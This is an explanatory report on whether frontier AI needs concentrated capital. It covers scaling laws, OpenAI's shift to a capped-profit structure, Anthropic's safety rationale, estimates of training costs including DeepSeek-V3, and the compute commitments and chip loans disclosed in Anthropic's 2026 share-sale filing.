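# Does frontier AI need concentrated capital, and what does that mean for safety and competition?

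## Why money became a safety question

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. Few organisations can build one, because it takes more computing capacity, or compute, than most companies and universities can afford. Some people who worry about serious harm from AI have concluded that a developer who shares the worry must raise very large sums or leave the technology to less careful rivals. Others reply that concentrating AI in a few rich companies is itself dangerous. The dispute became a practical one at OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and opened itself to investors within four years.

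### Training and scaling laws

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a frontier model in stages. They first collect and clean text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever a prediction is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. More recently, they have also made models more capable by letting them use more compute on each answer. The run that produces a released model is called the final training run. R&D compute includes that run, experiments and the making of artificial training data, but not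 the compute used to serve customers.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put a number on what compute buys. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so that lower is better. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

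L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, so each further cut of 10 per cent takes about 8 times as much compute as the one before. If a first training run costs $1 million, and prices and methods stay the same, a model with 10 per cent less loss costs about $8 million, the next 10 per cent cut about $68 million, and the one after that more than $550 million.

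Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the figures with a model named Chinchilla. Kaplan's group had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, an error that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, tilted their advice towards models that were too large and saw too little data. The corrected formula is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of text fragments in the training data, A and B are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the rule for turning this into a law about compute alone: multiply the two exponents and divide by their sum. The answer is about 0.15, and on that exponent it takes about 90 times the compute to halve the part of the loss that lies above the floor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*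 puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Even at that pace a halving takes nearly three years.

Developers pay because small reductions in loss have come with large gains in what models can do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) attributed most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, to a 250-fold increase in compute. Kaplan's exponent implies that this increase lowers the loss by only about a quarter. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a developer can spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

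Scaling laws have limits that matter to anyone who borrows money based on their predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models and warns against reading them as theorems. In tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute widened between the target run and the runs used to fit the formula. Lower loss also doesn't necessarily bring in revenue. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

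Compute is also a poor proxy for spending. Lu separates the abstract computation in the law from the time, power and hardware needed to carry it out, and better chips, number formats and model designs all make the same computation cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. The price of any fixed level of ability therefore falls quickly, but the price of being at the frontier depends on how much more compute the leaders decide to buy.

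### OpenAI outgrows its donors

OpenAI (2015) treated its lack of investors as an advantage in its founding statement of 11 December 2015, because researchers free of financial obligations could "better focus on a positive human impact". It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", though the copy of the press release posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) ends that phrase with "as is possible safely". Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

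That expectation lasted little more than a year. Much of the record comes from emails that OpenAI published in 2024, while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but they were written at the time. In a June 2017 email, released in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained what had changed. A big cluster of chips had once let its owner run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Now engineers could join hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. OpenAI had seen this in its own work on the video game Dota 2.

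A month later Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus running expenses. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. He also guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the same email, he predicted that robotics would be solved within three years and that OpenAI would solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs doctored to fool a model, by the end of August. The hardware figure looks just as optimistic, given that OpenAI and its partners had pledged $500 billion for data centres by early 2025.

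Donations to OpenAI fell far short of the $1 billion endowment that Fortune (2019) had described. In a post about its relationship with Musk, OpenAI (2024) put the total at less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Fortune also reported that many rival laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time, a disadvantage that donors could hardly remove.

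By the autumn of 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". In January 2018 Brockman still urged them to try to remain a nonprofit, to help keep the moral high ground. Musk left the next month. That December he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

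On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. It said it chose this structure because it needed to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and no existing legal form let it raise that much while serving its mission. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Any further returns went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft soon invested $1 billion. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called this petty cash compared with what the laboratory would need.

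All this happened before Kaplan's paper appeared in January 2020. OpenAI's leaders had already made their decision, based on results from a video game and an estimate of what Google had. The paper later supplied a published curve that supported it.

### Anthropic's bet

Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors and a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the $124 million from its first funding round on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people can steer and understand.

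*Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, gave Anthropic's full reasoning. Anthropic held that safety research has to be experimental and that the experiments need large models. Its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also had to learn how dangers and remedies change with model size. If large models did prove very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing evidence. Anthropic thought renting access to a competitor's model would not be enough, because researchers need a model in house to study its internal workings or retrain it.

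OpenAI reported a similar experience in *Planning for AGI and beyond*: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic safety researcher, lists failing to find enough compute as something that would undermine Anthropic's safety work.

The organisations making these statements need to raise money. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes talk of AGI as a driver of investment and a marketing and recruitment tool. The organisations' argument could still be right, but there is reason to ask for evidence from elsewhere, because a laboratory that puts its best people on its best models will tend to find that its best work came from those models. The statements also don't establish how much a team could learn from models six or twelve months behind the leaders.

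Anthropic admitted that research meant to make AI safer could speed up the release of dangerous systems, and called this "a difficult trade-off". It judged that excessive caution would also be a serious error, because it could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier.

### The case for large capital and the case against

Taken together, the two organisations' statements yield an argument with four premises.

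1. **Scaling drives capability.** More compute, well spent, produces more capable models, and developers can forecast roughly how much better they will be.
2. **Scaling needs very large funds.** Efficiency gains do not remove the need, because the leaders use them to train still stronger models.
3. **Safety research and influence need a place at the front.** Anthropic stressed the research. In its 2018 Charter OpenAI stressed the influence, on the ground that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".
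4. **A cautious developer with funds can hold that place.** A cautious developer is one that accepts cost or delay to reduce risk, judged by what it does as well as by what it says. The capability, money or time it gives up is the cost of caution, often called the safety tax.

If all four hold, a developer who cares about safety has strong reason to raise very large sums. Whether it should do so also depends on how its fundraising affects everyone else, which is where the opposing case begins.

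Capital is concentrated when a few organisations control most of the money and computing capacity for frontier models. Opponents hold that this reduces safety in its own right, because a small group then decides how much risk everybody runs and outsiders lack the means to check its work. The worry dates back to OpenAI's founding. OpenAI's Charter commits it to staying at the cutting edge and to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman (2026) returned to the theme in *Our principles*. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he offers wide access to AI but doesn't mention a plurality of competing providers, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier while speaking of decentralisation. The opponents' case is mainly about ownership of AI rather than access to it.

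Its supporters can accept that scaling drives capability, but they dispute the claim about funds when it is extended from this year's frontier to the long run. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower copy abilities cheaply. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that the leaders' advantage in compute will persist only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending. Supporters can also argue against the third premise that universities, auditors and regulators could do or demand much of the safety work without owning a frontier model, if the law or the developers gave them access.

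The sharpest disagreement is over whether a cautious developer can raise large amounts of capital and stay cautious. Investors who provide that much money expect a return, and another well-funded developer gives every rival a reason to hurry. Critics cite OpenAI as an example. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. But according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, state attorneys general required the new company's directors to consider only the charitable mission in matters of safety and security. The change in wording is also weak evidence that OpenAI's conduct changed.

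Defenders of large capital doubt that a cautious developer would make AI less concentrated by raising little money, because the companies already at the frontier would still lead. OpenAI's case for raising billions rested partly on the need to counter concentration. Musk warned in January 2018 that without drastic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance", and he wanted a counterweight to it.

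The evidence therefore has to answer three questions:

1. Does scaling need concentrated capital, or does it only need it for a few months at a time, until cheaper developers catch up?
2. Does concentration help or harm safety, compared with a field of many developers?
3. Can well-funded cautious developers keep pace with less cautious ones, and remain cautious while they do?

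## Estimates of what a frontier model costs to develop

How much a developer must raise depends on what a frontier model costs, and few developers publish the figure. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Anthropic gave a rare cost figure in early 2025, in a message that Willison (2025) reproduced, when it said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. For most other frontier models, the public has only outsiders' estimates.

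### How operations become dollars

Many of those estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems. Its researchers first estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run took, using either the chips and the length of the run or the model's design and the amount of training data. When they lack the data for either method, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose operation counts are known.

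The next step turns operations into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

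DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because DeepSeek published its design. From that design and the amount of training data, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips and did much of the arithmetic in a fast, low-precision number format, for which Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose the chips reached 20 per cent of that speed and rented for $2 an hour:

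1. Each chip performs 1.513 × 10¹⁵ × 0.20 × 3,600, or about 1.09 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.
2. The run needs 2.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.09 × 10¹⁸, or about 2.7 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, it costs about $5.3 million.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for this kind of training and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For the same model and the same number of operations, the cost ranges from $2.3 million under the most favourable combination to nearly $11 million under the least favourable.

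### Epoch's study of 2024

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) was the most thorough early attempt to track these costs. It covers 45 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it was released. Because developers can reuse their chips after a training run, the paper counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, rather than its full purchase price, and adds the cost of electricity. It assumes that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as newer chips do more for the same money.

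By this method, the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling every nine months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most expensive model at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. As a check, the team also priced the same runs at cloud rental prices for chips. The growth rate was almost the same, at 2.6 times a year, but the costs were about twice as high on average. The team considered the rental figures too high for most frontier developers, which own their chips or negotiate private deals.

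The estimated growth rate of costs is more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model. Cottier and colleagues judged a single estimate accurate only to within a factor of three or four, so GPT-4 could plausibly have cost anywhere from $10 million to $160 million. The factor is five for models trained on Google's own chips, which have no market price because Google does not sell them. Leaving those models out raises the estimated growth rate to 2.9 times a year. A revised version of the paper, covering 41 models, again found growth of 2.4 times a year.

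Counting only the value that hardware loses during training also leaves out most of the upfront cost. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million charged to the run. An established company can spread that sum over later models and the service it sells to customers. A newcomer has to raise the money at the start or find a cloud company willing to rent out chips on that scale. OpenAI rented its chips and owned little hardware in 2024, so its suppliers owned much of the capital behind its models.

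For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the team also included the cost of experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47 to 65 per cent of the total, staff 29 to 49 per cent including equity, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the hardware cost of the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million. These totals still leave out data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data. The team also had little evidence about experiments, so it used public information about a few older models and Meta's infrastructure to assume that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run.

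### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, assuming that costs kept growing 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million. They concluded in their summary for Epoch that only a few large organisations could keep up. Dario Amodei expected a run of that size sooner, saying in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. OpenAI seems not to have done so. Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about half that amount in total.

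Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is somewhat above the 2024 trend. Epoch estimates that the model cost $490 million to train, while the trend line gives roughly $310 million for that month. A gap of that size is well within the error of a single estimate. Epoch multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It got $490 million again when it used depreciation and electricity instead of rental prices, but this is only weak confirmation, because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from vague public statements by xAI.

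The evidence for 2026 is much thinner. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts the most expensive training run to date in Epoch's database. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, while the trend would have reached about $740 million. But the record can't rise until someone estimates the cost of newer models, and no well-documented public estimate seems to exist for the flagship models of 2026.

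Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer growth rate for training costs of 3.5 times a year. This fits with other trends: training compute grows fivefold a year, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. Starting from Grok 4, the cost of the largest training run would have passed $1 billion in the first half of 2026 at either the old rate or the new one. The forecast therefore looks about right or slightly late, though no measurement of an actual model confirms this.

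The largest training run also doesn't have to grow every year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute on the final run of GPT-5 than on the final run of GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total. The size of the final run is therefore an unreliable guide to whether frontier models are getting cheaper to develop.

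### Final runs are a small part of R&D compute

Denain and Wu measured how three companies split their R&D compute spending between final training runs and everything else, including models never released.

The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch, which used press accounts of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and another $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure and arrived at a total of $5 billion. The documents dated from September, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. For OpenAI's other models, it based the cost on estimates of the number of computing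 operations used to train them.

The evidence on the other two companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, is better in one respect, because both disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released in a window starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for training some months before a release. They ran the cost formula 50,000 times, drawing utilisation, chip prices and any unknown operation counts from plausible ranges.

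| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run they estimate cost $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 per cent, with an interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. This figure is too low because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the experiments behind them in the total. Z.ai's share is too high because its disclosed total covers rented computing services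 but not research on its own machines. For reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, the study's main text assumes utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent, but its appendix assumes 1 to 10 per cent. The difference matters because halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

None of this is likely to overturn the main result. Final runs would have to cost five times the central estimate at OpenAI, and four times at Z.ai, to make up half of R&D compute spending. At MiniMax, they would fall just short of half even if Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million, provided the other models cost what Denain and Wu think most likely. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, however, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

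Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax did spend a higher share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and errors this large, the comparison can't show whether followers save on exploration.

These shares also suggest that the 2024 study allowed too little for experiments. It assumed that development takes at most about 4 times the compute of the final training run. Measured by spending, the ratio was 4.4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and more than 10 at OpenAI. The comparison is inexact because a company's yearly total includes basic research and abandoned projects that belong to no released model, though a company that wants to stay at the frontier still has to pay for them.

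### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's own cost figure for V3, $5.576 million, drew wide attention because the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests. If a near-frontier model really cost so little, the argument for raising billions would be much weaker. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours and lasted less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek states that the estimate excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments change or remove one component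 to see what it contributes.

The sum therefore leaves out most of what Denain and Wu count as R&D compute, as well as salaries, data and chip purchases. DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, and the cost table has no entry for training that model either.

DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* calculates from the model's size and amount of training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million. This calculation relies on DeepSeek's description of the run. Anyone can confirm the model's size, because DeepSeek published the parameters, but outsiders can't confirm the amount of training data.

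V3's design also explains much of the gap with Western models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips and with similar or worse results. V3 has 671 billion parameters but needs fewer operations because it uses only 37 billion of them on each fragment of text, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. Needing fewer operations for a given result is roughly what the efficiency trends would lead one to expect, and it is consistent with the scaling laws.

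DeepSeek's training run for V3 was several times cheaper than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released two months later and cost a "few tens of millions" of dollars to train, according to Anthropic. This is a fairer comparison than the one with OpenAI's $5 billion, which makes V3 look almost a thousand times cheaper but covers a year of R&D compute at a larger company. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, the total R&D compute for V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries. That is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has published no such total and may have spent its money differently.

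### The cost of leading and the cost of copying

A developer that wants to lead must raise far more than the price of a final run. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company planning $1 billion of final runs would need more than $10 billion of R&D compute. At MiniMax's ratio, it would need about $4.4 billion. It would also have to pay for staff and for the compute that serves customers. Serving customers helps explain why Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for compute in 2026 at about $50 billion. It also helps explain why Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of that year.

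A developer that follows the leader may spend less to reach the same level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly savings from better algorithms at two- to sixfold, and Epoch puts the annual gain in chip performance per dollar at 49 per cent. Together, these make a fixed level of ability three to nine times cheaper after a year. A run that matched Grok 4 would then cost roughly $55 million to $165 million, against the original $490 million. Distillation could lower the cost further.

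These savings depend on the follower knowing the better methods and being able to get chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. Followers also have to run experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than three-quarters of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, though each company's total was less than a twentieth of what OpenAI had spent in 2024.

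How much a safety-focused developer must spend therefore depends on how recent its models need to be. If its research can only be done at the frontier, it has to pay for both exploration and training, which together already cost billions of dollars a year. If year-old models are recent enough, a budget in the hundreds of millions might be sufficient, and the developer could avoid training costs altogether if someone else has released a suitable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

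## Company filings and loans: how the money is raised

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus American companies file for their first sale of shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so it is better evidence than leaked documents or outside estimates, though the accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

### Revenue, compute and cash

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. The company reported a loss of about $80 billion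 for the half-year, but nearly all of it was an accounting entry, made because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value along with the company. Its operations produced $3.9 billion in cash.

Anthropic's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended filing of 2 November gives two main reasons. Anthropic had rented $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and had taken $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Multi-year contracts are cheaper, but a developer that signs them must pay even if its revenue stops growing.

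Before its share sale, Anthropic had spent little of what investors gave it. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the public had bought $93.5 billion of shares in the sale and that seven suppliers, among them Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, had bought another $26.0 billion. The company received all but about $2 billion of the total, before fees. Its first funding round, five years earlier, had raised $124 million.

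### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A company with that much cash needs more because it has signed contracts for compute that it will use years from now. Published totals for these contracts differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Forlini (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), Tully and Mowshowitz each calculated a different total from the October filing. Rijo took a higher total from the November amendment. Sean (*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026) and Global Data Center Hub (*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026) reported narrower totals.

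| Total | Account | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | The minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| $321.4 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 that had not yet started |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
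| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases |
| about $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments as a whole, in round figures |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September; nearly all are for compute and infrastructure |

The last figure is the most complete, because the October filing left that total blank and the amendment also covers deals made in October. Anthropic doesn't owe the full amount soon, since some contracts run for 20 years. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

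The non-cancellable part of the $630 billion matters more for Anthropic's solvency than the total. Tully reports that this part is 70 per cent, or about $441 billion. Anthropic's cash after the share sale, roughly $240 billion on the lower of the two counts, would cover a little over half of it. Customers have to supply the rest, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

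The contracts are so large because the leading developers are adding compute very quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses OpenAI's own figures for the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with each watt. The evidence for Anthropic is poorer. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but it reportedly spent only a little over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch thinks Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

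Some forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, including chips, at about $38 billion. At that price, going from 1.4 gigawatts to 5 or 6 would require $137 billion to $175 billion of new facilities. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Other companies buy the chips and construct the buildings, borrowing much of the money against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

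### A $34.5 billion loan for chips

The best-documented example is a loan for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how it works:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for this one transaction, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Keeping the lease, the chips and the debt in a single company lets lenders see exactly what they have a claim on.
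3. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due out by the summer of 2027. The debt therefore grows roughly in line with the equipment that lenders could seize.
4. AI XPV Platform uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic defaults, the chipmaker Broadcom, which gains when more TPUs go into use, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers most of what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

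The lenders fall into three classes:

| Class of debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get all of that, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would recover their full $30 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing, and the B lenders would share the other $2 billion. Chips lose value quickly, so a sale late in the lease would bring in much less, although by then Anthropic's rent would have paid off part of the debt.

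The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. That difference overstates the value of the guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders, and that alone would get Anthropic a lower rate. None of the debt has priority without also having the guarantee, so the two effects can't be separated. The B loan, which supplied 13 per cent of the money, does show that some investors would lend billions of dollars backed only by Anthropic's rent and a second claim on used chips.

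Separate loans finance the buildings. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which a firm called Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. In return, it received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75 per cent there, two percentage points more than on the guaranteed A2 debt for the chips. Epoch attributes the higher rate to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

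Broadcom also gives Anthropic credit directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay the rent on another set of chips with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter instead of being paid in cash. At 9 per cent, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would become a debt of $1.56 billion. That rate is higher than the unguaranteed B lenders charge. Anthropic has more than $100 billion in the bank, so paying rent this way would be strange unless it expects to need that cash for something else.

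### Lending terms in the autumn of 2026

In August 2026, Epoch concluded from these loans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors had provided almost $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By May 2026 that revenue was above $47 billion, so the company should be able to support far larger loans. Epoch's conclusion is based on a single developer whose loans succeeded, and lenders arranged much of the money early in the year, when they were eager for such deals.

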